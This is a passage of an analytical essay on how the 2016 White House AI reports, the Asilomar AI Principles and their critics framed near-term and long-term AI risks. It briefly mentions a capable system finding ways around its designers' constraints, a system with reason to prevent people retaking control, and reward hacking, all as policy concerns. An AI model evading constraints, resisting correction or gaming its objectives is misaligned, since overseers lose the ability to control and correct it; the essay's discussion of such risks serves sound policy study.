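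In one area, the right policy might have depended on whether fears about superintelligence were justified. The research plan has a section on pursuing general AI, which the National Science and Technology Council thought would need sustained, long-term research. Faster progress towards general AI was good if the fears were groundless, but if they were justified, it was good only if safety research kept ahead, and a prudent official might have funded safety first. The plan supported both kinds of research without comparing how fast each was moving. In the plan's defence, the Future of Life Institute also preferred speeding up safety research to slowing down AI.

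The government already took a different kind of precaution with autonomous weapons. The National Science and Technology Council explained that a 2012 Defense Department directive requires senior officials to review any weapon that can select and attack targets with lethal force by itself, once before formal development begins and again before the armed forces use it. The directive neither bans nor encourages such weapons, and it uses almost no resources if nobody proposes one.

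A similar review for AI systems above some level of generality would have been a small burden if the fears were groundless and might have been very valuable if they weren't. It would have faced serious practical objections, since officials in 2016 would have struggled to define the level and private laboratories don't take orders from the Defense Department. But the Council didn't discuss any such rule, so its claim that the policies were "almost exactly the same" applies only to the policies it had thought of.

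### Practising on present risks

The idea that present problems prepare people for later ones is strongest when both have the same cause. The National Science and Technology Council observed that fairness and safety are related at a technical level, because in both cases engineers are trying to prevent unintended behaviour. It borrowed an example from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in which a website trains a model to detect false names. False names tend to be fanciful, so the model learns that a unique first name is probably false.

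Suppose the training data covers 10,000 people, 100 of whom belong to an ethnic minority with its own first names. If each name belongs to one person in a hundred within its group, each majority name appears 99 times and each minority name only once. The model will flag the minority's names as probably false, even though nobody was prejudiced, the data represented the population accurately, and the model is accurate overall, as its designers asked. An official who has dealt with a case like this will find it easier to believe that a more powerful system could follow its instructions and still do harm.

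The Council also wanted agencies to involve senior technical experts when writing rules for AI products. This is probably the strongest argument for starting with present risks, because an agency with nobody who understood machine learning in 2016 would have been unprepared if general AI had arrived later.

Not all the methods for making current AI safe would work on a much more capable system. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the safety workshop that the best protection against unintended outcomes was extensive testing, in which engineers write a long list of things that could go wrong and a test for each. This would have helped with Google's "gorilla" labels, because the developers had checked the software's accuracy on photos in general but not on faces. But it wouldn't help with an outcome that nobody had listed. A very capable system is more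 likely to produce such outcomes, since it can find ways around its constraints that its designers didn't think of.

Driverless cars show a further limit. According to the Council, Americans suffer about one road death for every 100 million miles they drive. If a fleet of driverless cars is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, the chance that it covers n hundred million miles without a death is about e⁻ⁿ, or 5 percent when n is 3. A company would therefore need about 300 million miles without a death before a regulator could be fairly confident that its cars were safer than human drivers. It can collect that evidence because everyone else can learn from a fatal crash, but nobody could collect a similar record for a system whose first serious failure might leave no one able to learn from it.

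AAAI took the opposite view in its submission, writing that losing control of an AI system was "no different" from losing control of any other autonomous system. That is true of a drone with a faulty sensor, but much less obvious for a system that can rewrite its own software. Experience with privacy law or biased sentencing tools would teach us little about losing control of such a system. The Council's answer was to fund research on later problems at the same time, so its approach depended heavily on its research plan.

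### What the research plan would fund

The first of the National Science and Technology Council's seven strategies called for long-term investments, meaning research that might take five, ten or more years to produce results. The World Wide Web and deep learning both took over 30 years to develop from their foundations in the 1960s. Because "long-term" here refers to the wait for results, the strategy covers better sensors, robots and computer chips as well as general AI.

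The case for public funding was that companies would spend too little on basic research, because a firm that does it bears the whole cost while its competitors share the benefits. The National Science and Technology Council cited estimates that research spending was a quarter to a half of the level that would be best for growth. The argument applies well to long-term safety. A laboratory that discovered how to make a self-improving system keep its original goals would help every other laboratory and might earn nothing from it. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI suggested in his submission that public funding could help researchers work on value alignment early instead of reacting to serious problems later.

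Safety has its own strategy in the plan. The National Science and Technology Council gave four reasons why AI systems are hard to make safe:

- They work in surroundings too complicated to test fully.
- They may change unpredictably as they learn.
- Their programmed goals may differ from what the programmer meant.
- People may respond to them in unexpected ways.

None of these four problems requires superintelligence, and the plan treats them all as ordinary. It calls for research on explanation, trust, verification and validation, and protection against attack.

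Only the last paragraph of the safety strategy is about "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It begins with the possibility that AI systems may eventually make substantial changes to their own software, and it calls for four kinds of research:

- systems that monitor themselves for consistency with their designers' original goals
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it
- value learning, in which a system infers what its users want
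- frameworks of values that provably survive when a system modifies itself

This is close to the long-term half of the 2015 research priorities, which the plan cites. The main omission is corrigibility. Elsewhere the plan says people tend to trust systems that are "recoverable", meaning that a user can take back control when they want to, but it doesn't discuss a system that might have a reason to prevent that.

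The plan allocated no money to any of this. It set objectives for the government as a whole, let each agency pursue its own priorities within them, and recommended that someone work out how to put the objectives into practice. An official at a science agency could cite the paragraph to justify a grant for long-term safety research, such as work on value learning, but no agency had to make one.

### Watching for general AI

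If general AI was decades away, the government would need a way to tell when it was getting close. The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers at the workshops how to do this, and their answers fell into three groups. Some would watch for a single system that could handle a wide range of loosely defined tasks, such as a robot as good as a person at all the routine cleaning in a house. Others would look for one method that could do the work of several. A third group named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster. For example, a program that had learned to translate English into Spanish might then need much less training to translate Chinese into French, or even to write poetry in Russian.

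These were reasonable signs to watch for, and the AI100 panel had offered none. But the Council didn't say what the government should do if one appeared. The Council asked its subcommittee to report to senior officials on milestones, and to consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". It also relied on companies to report their progress voluntarily, although it recognised that competition might make them more secretive.

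President Barack Obama made the same case in a Wired interview that MIRI quoted. He thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. But he saw "some prudence" in benchmarks that would show general intelligence developing. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, "our kids, or our grandkids" would be able to figure it out.

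Obama's version shows more clearly that the argument assumes a warning will come, and that it will come early enough to be useful. Deep learning took more than 30 years to mature, according to the research plan, which is a reason to doubt the second assumption. If value alignment needed 30 years of research and the benchmarks gave ten years' notice, researchers who waited for the benchmarks would start 20 years too late. That is a good reason to begin the research at once, as Obama's own administration had recommended.

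### Reviews from both sides

The first reactions from people who worried about superintelligence were friendly. MIRI called the report "very promising" and hoped it would lead to a deeper conversation about the future of AI.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, approved for the opposite reason. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"*, Bundy (2017) thought the Council had "wisely" ignored the Singularity because it was far off, if it came at all, and the immediate actions would be the same. He called narrow AI systems "idiot savants" and saw no sign that progress on general AI would improve.

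Bundy's complaints were about the present. He argued that a doctor who takes responsibility for a diagnosis needs to know how the machine reached it, and that the Council hadn't discussed how to solve that problem. It had said little about privacy and nothing about the personal data that companies such as Facebook and Google were collecting. He warned that jobs might disappear faster than society could adjust, with a period of mass unemployment that could reach the professions, but the Council had left employment and weapons for others to deal with later. Bundy also wanted more done to help the public understand the difference between narrow and general AI. That criticism is a little harsh, because the Council had explained the difference at some length.

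The Council set superintelligence aside, but according to Bundy's review, it still avoided several of the hardest questions about present problems. This gives reason to doubt that setting superintelligence aside would make those problems easier to address. The government had left the questions unanswered because they were difficult and politically sensitive, not because it was worried about superintelligence.

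Bill Hibbard, who had written a book on superintelligent machines in 2002, made the strongest objection to the Council's reasoning. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) cited the Council's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to that of mobile computing. He thought the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew better and didn't want to alarm the public, but he gave no evidence.

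Hibbard argued that this underestimate had led to weak recommendations. The Council wanted agencies to check that AI systems bought with certain federal grants were reasonably transparent, while Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. To guard against misuse of the disclosed information, he also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, as it already did with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

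Part of his proposal makes sense without any fear of superintelligence. He mentioned Volkswagen, which had hidden its emissions cheating in software it could protect as a trade secret. But a worldwide search for powerful AI systems is worth the trouble only if they might be extremely dangerous, so whether a government adopted that policy would depend on whether it took the fears seriously.

Hibbard's case was weak on timing. He reasoned that minds have a physical basis, so technology will "inevitably" produce better ones. That physical basis is a good reason to think such machines are possible, but it doesn't show whether they will arrive in 20 years or 200. A reader could accept everything he wrote about brains and still agree with the Council that a global detection programme could wait.

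### What the administration and safety researchers gained

The main benefit to the administration was that it could acknowledge fears of superintelligence without having to do much about them. Agencies could concentrate on cars, drones and biased risk scores, where they already had some authority. Furman and others could keep asking for more AI research without first settling whether AI might end in catastrophe. The report also pleased both Bundy and MIRI, although they disagreed about most other things.

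Safety researchers gained official recognition, which they badly needed because AAAI was telling the White House that the public had been misled about superintelligence. Amodei spoke at the June workshop on safety and control, and the National Science and Technology Council reprinted all five problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* for policymakers. The Council also recommended that AI and safety professionals build "a mature field of AI safety engineering". In return, researchers who worked on superintelligence had to accept the label "speculative" and only one paragraph, at the end of the research plan's safety strategy.

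NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, updated the research plan under the next president as *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019). Monitoring for general AI was less certain to continue. According to slides from the HPC User Forum, a supercomputing group, the charter of the subcommittee responsible for it ran only until 31 July 2017. Unless officials renewed it, the charter would expire decades before the Council expected to see general AI.

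## What did the Asilomar principles file under "longer-term issues"?

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists five principles under "Longer-term Issues". They concern the limits of AI, its importance, its risks, systems that improve themselves, and superintelligence. None of them gives a date or a probability. The other 18 principles fall under "Research Issues" (five) and "Ethics and Values" (13). The institute had brought researchers, executives and scholars to Asilomar in January 2017 to see what they could agree on about AI, including superintelligence. Three months earlier, the White House had advised that superintelligence should have little impact on policy.

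### How the list was made

According to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers began by reading other groups' reports on the opportunities and threats of AI. They compiled a long list of opinions about how to manage the technology and shortened it by looking for overlaps. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, called the result "something like a meta-analysis" in *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017). He signed partly because the institute wasn't just adding another set of principles to those from Stanford, the White House and the IEEE, an engineers' association.

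Before the conference, the organisers surveyed attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed it, added several principles and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled everyone on every version. At least 90 percent of participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

The institute's attendance list in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) has 157 people. IIIM, a research institute whose director attended, put the figure at 150. In their critical paper *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) wrote that there were over 1,000 participants, which must be a mistake.

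If all 157 participants voted, any 16 of them could block a principle. But the 90 percent rule applied to each principle separately, so it doesn't show that 90 percent of participants accepted the whole list. If every principle had only just passed, participants would have rejected an average of 2.3 principles each.

The threshold favoured wording that few people could object to. Gizmodo reported that discussions were often contentious, and that the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the institute, saw some vagueness as a strength. He hoped people would interpret the call for "beneficial intelligence" in many ways.

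### Five principles without a date

The *capability caution* principle is that, without a consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Signatories agree not to plan as if machines will never get past some level, but they don't have to believe that machines will, or that general AI will arrive this century. The White House's forecast that human-level AI was very unlikely by 2036 is compatible with the principle, because it is about a date. The AI100 panel's remark that superhuman robots were probably not even possible is much harder to reconcile with it.

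The caution applies in only one direction, since no principle warns against strong assumptions that AI *will* become superintelligent. Someone certain that it will could sign without difficulty. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), the institute's own commentary, went further than the text, arguing that it was "safer to assume that there are no upper limits" until evidence showed otherwise. That doesn't follow, because not knowing where the limits are doesn't justify assuming either that they are low or that there are none.

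The *importance* principle is that advanced AI could bring about "a profound change in the history of life on Earth", and that people should plan for it with "commensurate care and resources". The word "could" makes the prediction hard to deny, and the principle leaves open whether the change would be good or bad. It also doesn't specify how much to spend, so one signatory might want $10 million a year for safety research and another $10 billion.

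The *risks* principle requires that all risks from AI, especially catastrophic or existential ones (those that threaten humanity's survival), be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact." Expected impact normally means the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a sceptic who thinks the probability is near zero can sign the principles and still conclude that almost nothing needs to be done.

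Lin worried that multiplying a harm's probability by its size could mislead people when the harm is enormous but extremely unlikely. In his example, a disaster has a 0.000001 percent chance of happening, or one in 100 million. If it killed all of the about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, the expected toll would be 75 deaths, which wouldn't justify much spending. If the calculation also includes 10 quadrillion people who would otherwise have lived in the future, the expected loss is 100 million lives, which would justify almost any spending. The principle doesn't specify whether to count future people.

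Nate Soares of MIRI raised a different objection in *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?* (Conn, 2017). He argued that attention should be proportional to how much good it does, not to the size of the risk. If research can remove a ten-thousandth of a risk with an expected toll of a million deaths, it saves 100 lives, while the same effort saves 5,000 if it can halve a risk with an expected toll of 10,000. The home-insurance argument of 2015 had also left out how much research could reduce the risk.

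Soares also suggested a version "that has more teeth", which stated that machines able to learn and plan at least as well as people pose "enormous global accident risks" if developers mishandle them. That version would have committed signatories to a belief about AI, and it would probably have had trouble reaching 90 percent agreement.

The *recursive self-improvement* principle is stricter than the risks principle, which lets signatories do less if they think the danger is remote. It requires "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number. But it doesn't describe the measures or say who should impose them. It also doesn't clearly cover a system that starts copying itself when nobody meant it to, because it is limited to systems "designed to" do this.

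The *common good* principle is the only one that mentions superintelligence by name. Under it, developers should build superintelligence only in the service of "widely shared ethical ideals", and for all humanity "rather than one state or organization". This raises the question of who benefits from a very powerful machine, a question the 2015 research priorities hardly discussed. A company can still build one if it claims to be doing so for everyone, and the principle makes nobody responsible for checking. Lin thought this might be the most ambitious of the 23 principles because people would first have to work out which ethical values they share.

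### Alignment among the ethical principles

Several of the concerns that people had about superintelligence appear under "Ethics and Values" instead.

| Principle | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety | Systems that are safe and secure throughout their working lives, and verifiably so where feasible | Who decides what is feasible |
| Value alignment | Highly autonomous systems whose goals and behaviour match human values | Whose values |
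| Human control | People choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI | Whether they can take a decision back |
| Non-subversion | People who control highly advanced AI respect and improve society's civic processes | What a healthy society looks like |
| AI arms race | No arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Whether to ban the weapons |

Timing explains why weapons are in this group. Toby Walsh, an AI professor who signed the principles, said that armed forces were already in a race and would be fielding "stupid AI". Timing is a much weaker explanation for the value alignment and non-subversion principles, which refer to "highly autonomous" and "highly advanced" systems. The 2015 document had placed the problem of matching a very general system's goals to human values in its long-term half.

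Moving alignment made the principle independent of any prediction about superintelligence. An engineer who thinks general AI is impossible can still accept that a highly autonomous machine should do what people want. Anca Dragan of Berkeley explained the principle without mentioning superintelligence. She said robots won't revolt but will "try to optimize whatever we tell them to do", so people need to tell them the right thing. Francesca Rossi of IBM wanted the principle to also cover systems that only advise a person who makes the final decision.

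A list of ethical principles also makes it easy to confuse the technical problem of getting a machine to pursue the goal its designers intend with the moral and political problem of choosing that goal. Gizmodo quoted the neighbouring *human values* principle, which is about dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity, and called it "value alignment". Lin told Gizmodo that people at Asilomar had talked a lot about alignment with human values, but with "little discussion of what these human values are". He thought that a perfectly aligned system with the wrong values would be a terrible technology or even a weapon.

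The human control principle is weaker than its name suggests. Aguirre illustrated it with a traffic jam after a mudslide. He sat still for an hour while Google Maps kept showing a 48-minute trip, and eventually he drove home another way. He could ignore the app because it only gave advice. If he had chosen to let a machine drive, the principle would have been satisfied even if he couldn't make the machine turn round. None of the 23 principles explicitly requires systems to accept correction or shutdown, although this was one of the main long-term problems in the 2015 research priorities.

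### Weld against Yampolskiy

Signatories disagreed about the principles they had signed. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the capability caution principle because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind. But it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman general AI was an immediate danger. He called this "a distraction" from nearer and probably bigger problems, such as job loss or a terrorist programming an AI system to kill.

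Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the opposite view. He pointed out that cryptography researchers assume the worst case by default. He thought that people working on AI safety should likewise assume that AI "will become maximally capable" and prepare for that, because they would still be well prepared if they turned out to be wrong.

The comparison works best where precautions take little effort. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try and requires almost no extra computation, so a cryptographer can easily plan for a very powerful attacker. Preparing for a maximally capable AI takes researchers and money that could go to something else. Weld's point was that if the machine never arrives, society has lost whatever those people would have done about jobs or terrorism. *The capability caution principle and the principle of maximal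 awkwardness* defended the worst-case approach with the example of a new explosive, which people should test from as far away as possible. That is sensible, but standing further back takes much less effort than preparing for a maximally capable AI.

Weld objected to the idea that superhuman AI is coming soon, a claim the principle doesn't make. He applauded research on general AI but worried that the subject was getting disproportionate attention.

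Weld's better argument was that the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on what it has the power to do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was far more intelligent than Knight Capital's trading software but couldn't hurt anyone, while the trading software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. If Weld is right, an upper limit on intelligence is the wrong thing to focus on, at least for now. He wanted more work on explainable machine learning, which doctors would need long before anyone had to decide whether to trust a general AI.

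Other people supported the capability caution principle for reasons that had little to do with caution. Guruduth Banavar of IBM endorsed it because he wanted very capable machines and didn't want "artificial limits on how advanced AI can be". Yampolskiy endorsed it because he feared such machines. The principle's 90 percent support is therefore poor evidence that participants agreed about the danger.

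### Hibbard's refusal to sign

Bill Hibbard, who had criticised the White House for underestimating AI, thought the longer-term principles on capability caution and importance were correct. But in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he refused to sign because the list, like the White House report, gave the public no right to know what advanced AI systems were for and how they worked.

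The list has two principles on transparency. Under one, people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and under the other, they should get an explanation when an autonomous system is involved in a court's decision. Hibbard thought these much too narrow, because many effects of advanced AI would be too subtle to notice as harm. A talking machine that had been a child's constant companion could shift the child's political opinions without any identifiable failure. The *personal privacy* principle wouldn't help much either, because it gives people control over the data they generate but, according to Hibbard, doesn't cover how others use that data.

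Hibbard answered the objection that openness would help bad actors build dangerous systems by citing Andrew Ng, who had said that data gives a company a more lasting advantage than algorithms. That was a reasonable answer for 2017, though it assumes that bad actors can't get the data. Hibbard's claim that signing would indicate acceptance of the omission was less convincing, since people often sign incomplete statements because they agree with what is there.

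Hibbard's complaint also doesn't fit the division into ethical and longer-term issues. He wanted disclosure mainly because of what superintelligent machines might do, but such a rule would have applied immediately to political advertising. He had attended the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico and said he could have argued for such a principle if the institute had invited him to Asilomar. The principle would probably have failed to get 90 percent support with senior people from Google, Facebook, Apple and IBM in the room.

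### Blue and Hogan's criticism

Blue and Hogan objected that the whole process promoted *longtermism*, which they describe as a movement to protect people in the distant future by preventing catastrophes now. They also argued that the process shut out the public and strengthened the industry's control over the rules for AI.

Their case relies on a comparison with the biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975. Those scientists mostly worked with public money and discussed laboratory hazards they understood. In 2000, many of the organisers returned for a follow-up workshop and concluded that the original model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had become so strong. Paul Berg, who had led the 1975 effort, later warned that once corporate scientists dominated a field it would "simply be too late" for scientists to regulate it this way. Elon Musk was a sponsor of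 the 2017 AI conference, and its guests included Google's co-founder Larry Page and the heads of DeepMind and OpenAI.

The weakest criticism of the principles is that they are longtermist. Only five of the 23 are about longer-term issues, and none mentions future generations. Blue and Hogan emphasised the preamble's phrase "decades and centuries ahead", but it describes the benefits of AI. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all five, since a catastrophe in 2040 would kill many of them. A longtermist could use the risks principle to justify enormous spending by counting future people, as in Lin's example, but nothing in the text requires counting them.

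Blue and Hogan also wrote that the principles assume AI will become superintelligent, but the text doesn't support this. The capability caution principle rules out only strong assumptions about the limits of AI, and the common good principle sets conditions for building superintelligence without predicting that anyone will build it.

Only two of the conference's five half-day sessions, both on Saturday, were about human-level AI and superintelligence, contrary to Blue and Hogan's claim that it focused on doomsday speculation. The other three covered economics, law, policy and ethics. A separate workshop for the Future of Life Institute's grant-holders, held just beforehand, did spend more time on advanced AI. The institute's photo caption includes Meredith Whittaker, whom Blue and Hogan listed among the critics of AI who were conspicuously absent. Timnit Gebru, Joy Buolamwini and Safiya Noble,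 whom they also named, don't appear on the attendance list. Kate Crawford, who according to the institute's *Participants & Attendees* (2017) had co-chaired a White House symposium on the near-term effects of AI, spoke on the law panel. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on policy.

The critics were right about the public, because the institute asked for public discussion only after it had settled the list. The 90 percent rule did stop the institute from imposing its opinions on the room, since 16 objectors could defeat any principle. But the institute chose who was in the room and wrote the first draft, and the vote couldn't show what anyone outside thought. The complaint about industry also has some merit, because none of the principles calls for a regulator or a penalty. Lin said "we're going to be in for a rough ride" if principles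 were the main line of defence, but he defended unenforced norms by pointing out that the United States broadly follows the treaty against landmines without having signed it.

### California, and the call for a pause

Vague wording helped the Asilomar principles spread. By 2023, almost 1,800 AI researchers and almost 4,000 other people had signed them. The 2015 open letter had more signatories, at least 8,000, but signing it meant agreeing to much less.

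The California legislature also supported the principles. Kevin Kiley, a member of the Assembly, told Techwire he was bringing a resolution because AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He recommended the principles by naming the people behind them, including the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. Open States' *ACR 215* (2018) records that the Assembly passed the resolution on 25 June 2018 and the Senate on 30 August.

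The California Legislature's *ACR-215 23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) reprints all 23 principles and expresses support for them as "guiding values" for AI and related public policy. It provides no funding and assigns no tasks to any agency. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) calls the resolution "legislation", but acknowledges that the principles create no enforceable policy. The resolution's introductory clauses discuss healthcare, finance, education and other fields that AI might disrupt in the coming decades, and it mentions superintelligence only in the reprinted list.

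A nearly identical resolution followed in 2023. According to Open States' *ACR 96* (2023), the Assembly adopted it 74 to 0 on 14 August, and the Senate sent it to a committee nine days later. The record lists no Senate vote, so only the 2018 resolution counts as an endorsement by the whole legislature.

The 2023 resolution came shortly after the heads of several AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) told members that the resolution "does not speak specifically to the existential threat" in that statement, yet the analysis also reprints the risks principle, which explicitly mentions existential risks. The committee's staff evidently read the list as ordinary ethical guidelines. That was an easy mistake to make, since eighteen principles on research and ethics come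 before the longer-term ones, and it may have helped the resolution pass without opposition.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. According to Blue and Hogan, the letter quoted the Asilomar importance principle near the beginning and complained that the level of planning and management it called for wasn't happening.

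The principle alone can't support the 2023 letter's demand for a pause. Someone who agreed in 2017 that advanced AI deserved commensurate care could think in 2023 that laboratories were already taking enough care, or that a pause would do no good. The letter also relied on the judgement that current efforts fell short, which nobody at Asilomar had voted on. Still, the institute could cite a "longer-term" principle in support of immediate action because the principle didn't include a date.

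By September 2025, the Future of Life Institute was calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. This went further than the common good principle.

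## Did "long-term" mean the same thing in every document?

"Long-term" meant different things in different documents. In 2015 Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used it for the problems of very capable machines, regardless of when they might be built, while the AI100 panel set its limit by date. The National Science and Technology Council used the word for superintelligence in one report and for research that would take a long time in another. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) compared how researchers had defined "near-term" and "long-term", and found that the terms combined four different distinctions.

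### Four dimensions

*Capabilities* refers to how advanced the AI is. A car that misreads a road sign is a problem with current systems, but a machine would have to be much more advanced to outplan its operators.

*Impacts* are short-term or long-term depending on when society feels them. Suppose a bank's software wrongly denies a 30-year-old a mortgage in 2018. The software is ordinary, but because of the error she may have less to retire on in 2055 and less to leave her children.

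*Certainty* is how well people understand the problem. Researchers can measure how often a face-recognition program misidentifies people, but not how a superintelligent machine would behave.

*Extremity* means how bad the harm is and how many people it affects. A chatbot that insults one customer is at one end of this scale, and human extinction is at the other.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treated capabilities and impacts as two interpretations of the word "term", since both refer to time. They thought certainty and extremity were better understood as motives for choosing a problem. Some people choose one because they are more certain about it, and others because the stakes are high.

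If each of the four dimensions were either near or far, a concern could have any of 16 combinations (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). "Near-term" and "long-term" fit only the two combinations in which all four dimensions agree, so the other 14 have no name. This exaggerates the problem a little, because the dimensions tend to go together. But each dimension is also a matter of degree, so even 16 categories would oversimplify the differences.

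Researchers' definitions of the two terms often overlapped or left gaps between them. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone pointed out that he defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by AI's capability. Reward hacking therefore counts as both, because engineers already struggle with it and expect it to get worse. A new kind of fraud that appeared in three years, using slightly better software, would count as neither.

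Mixed definitions also led people to argue past each other. In 2016, Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warning about superintelligence with a survey in which experts didn't expect such machines soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument didn't depend on superintelligence arriving soon. Etzioni was talking about when the capability would arrive, and Bostrom about how extreme the harm would be. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at the time, which the survey couldn't settle.

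### The main documents

*Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* uses "long-term" the most consistently of the main documents, because its long-term half is almost entirely about capabilities. The AI100 panel's 2030 limit was closest to the impacts dimension, since the panel asked what city life would be like by then.

Prunkl and Whittlestone cited the White House as an example of equating "long-term" with general AI. That is accurate for the Council's policy report, although the report's use of the term also depended on certainty. In a passage that MIRI quoted, the Council called the loss of human control a "dystopian vision" and a longstanding subject of science fiction. It contrasted this with many researchers' hope that intelligent systems would work as helpers, trainers and teammates. The Council also used "long-term" to describe research that is slow to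 produce results, a meaning that none of Prunkl and Whittlestone's four dimensions covers.

Despite its heading, the "Longer-term Issues" section of the Asilomar principles is mainly about how extreme AI's effects could be. It refers to profound change in the history of life and to catastrophic or existential risks. The principle on risks would apply just as well to a catastrophe next year.

Amodei and colleagues hardly needed the term, because they had sorted problems by cause.

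The table shows where six concerns ended up.

| Concern | 2015 research priorities | Amodei and colleagues (2016) | AI100 (2016) | White House reports (2016) | Asilomar principles (2017) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Both short-term and long-term | One of five main problems | Not among its eight domains | A practical safety problem, taken from *Concrete Problems* | Not named |
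| Value alignment | Long-term | No section of its own | Not among its eight domains | Long-term research, though mistaken goals are a present difficulty | Ethics and Values |
| Loss of jobs | Short-term | Mentioned, then left to others | Tasks by 2030; shared wealth in the "longer term" | Short-term | Ethics and Values, as shared prosperity |
| Autonomous weapons | Short-term | Mentioned, then left to others | Left out as military | A matter for present policy | Ethics and Values |
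| Privacy | Short-term | Mentioned, then left to others | A present concern | A present concern, but little discussed | Ethics and Values |
| Self-improving systems | Long-term | Left out | Not among its eight domains | Long-term research | Longer-term Issues |

Some documents omit a concern because it falls outside their subject, which doesn't mean that anyone thought the concern was far off. The AI100 panel's report, "Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030", leaves out weapons because it is about life in a city. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" leaves out privacy because it is about accidents, and a breach of privacy isn't necessarily an accident.

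### Value alignment

The classification of value alignment changed the most. A January 2015 document listed it as a long-term problem, but two years later a list from the same institute included it as an ordinary ethical value.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark classed specifying an AI's values as a long-term problem because it is hard to write down values for an agent that acts in many areas of life. In the short-term half of their paper, they discussed single applications, such as how a self-driving car should weigh a small chance of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property.

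Suppose a self-driving car can avoid $2,000 of damage to a parked van by swerving, but swerving carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring a pedestrian. A rule that tells the car to swerve values an injury at less than $20 million, because $2,000 divided by 1/10,000 is $20 million. The designers can debate that figure, choose one and write it into the software. An agent that ran a hospital, a bank and a household would need many such figures, including some for choices nobody had thought of. "Long-term" here referred to this range of decisions rather than to a date.

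The White House's research plan treated the gap between what programmers write and what they mean as an everyday difficulty, but put value learning under long-term safety. It therefore separated the difficulty from one possible remedy, since a system that learns what its users want could help when programmers can't write it down.

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute put value alignment under "Ethics and Values" because its headings had changed, not because anyone had discovered that the problem was closer than they had thought. "Short-term" and "long-term" are meant to be opposites, but something can be both an ethical value and a longer-term issue. Value alignment was both, and the institute had to choose one heading. Someone who compared only the headings would think the field had changed its mind about how close the problem was.

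### Loss of jobs

The documents agree much more about jobs, at least on the surface. None of them treats job loss as mainly a long-term problem, because ordinary software was already taking over tasks. Peter Stone, who chaired the AI100 panel, told Stanford News that people should begin to address the effects on jobs and incomes immediately (*Stanford-hosted study examines how AI might affect urban life in 2030*).

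But "short-term" describes only the technology here. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark warned that automation might push incomes further towards a power law, a pattern in which a few people receive most of the money. In a well-known version, the top 20 percent of people get 80 percent of the income. Applying the same split twice more within the top group gives the top 0.8 percent about 51 percent. If the economy moved in that direction in the 2020s, the change could still affect what people inherit in the 2080s.

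"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" noted that unemployment is closely linked to unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, and raised the question of which policies could break those links. A town that loses its main employer may need decades to recover. Job loss is therefore a near-term concern when classified by the capabilities that cause it, but may be a long-term one when classified by its impacts. The AI100 panel came closest to making this distinction when it discussed the tasks that machines would take over first separately from the wealth that people would have to share later.

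### The AI Now report of 2016

The first AI Now report stated its time horizon in its subtitle, "The Social and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies in the Near-Term". The report came out of a New York symposium that Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker organised as one of the White House's 2016 AI workshops. According to the AI Now Institute's *2016 symposium*, 100 experts spent a day in a closed workshop on inequality, labour, ethics and healthcare, followed by a free public event in the evening.

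The organisers chose the near term on purpose. Crawford gave a reason in The New York Times the same year, calling fears about existential risk "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted by Prunkl and Whittlestone). The symposium's partners, who included the president's economic and science advisers, also had an obvious use for advice about hospitals and employers that were already buying AI.

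In AI Now's research, "near-term" meant current systems, immediate effects and problems that people could document. Prunkl and Whittlestone charted capabilities on one axis and impacts on the other, and put this research in the corner where both are near-term.

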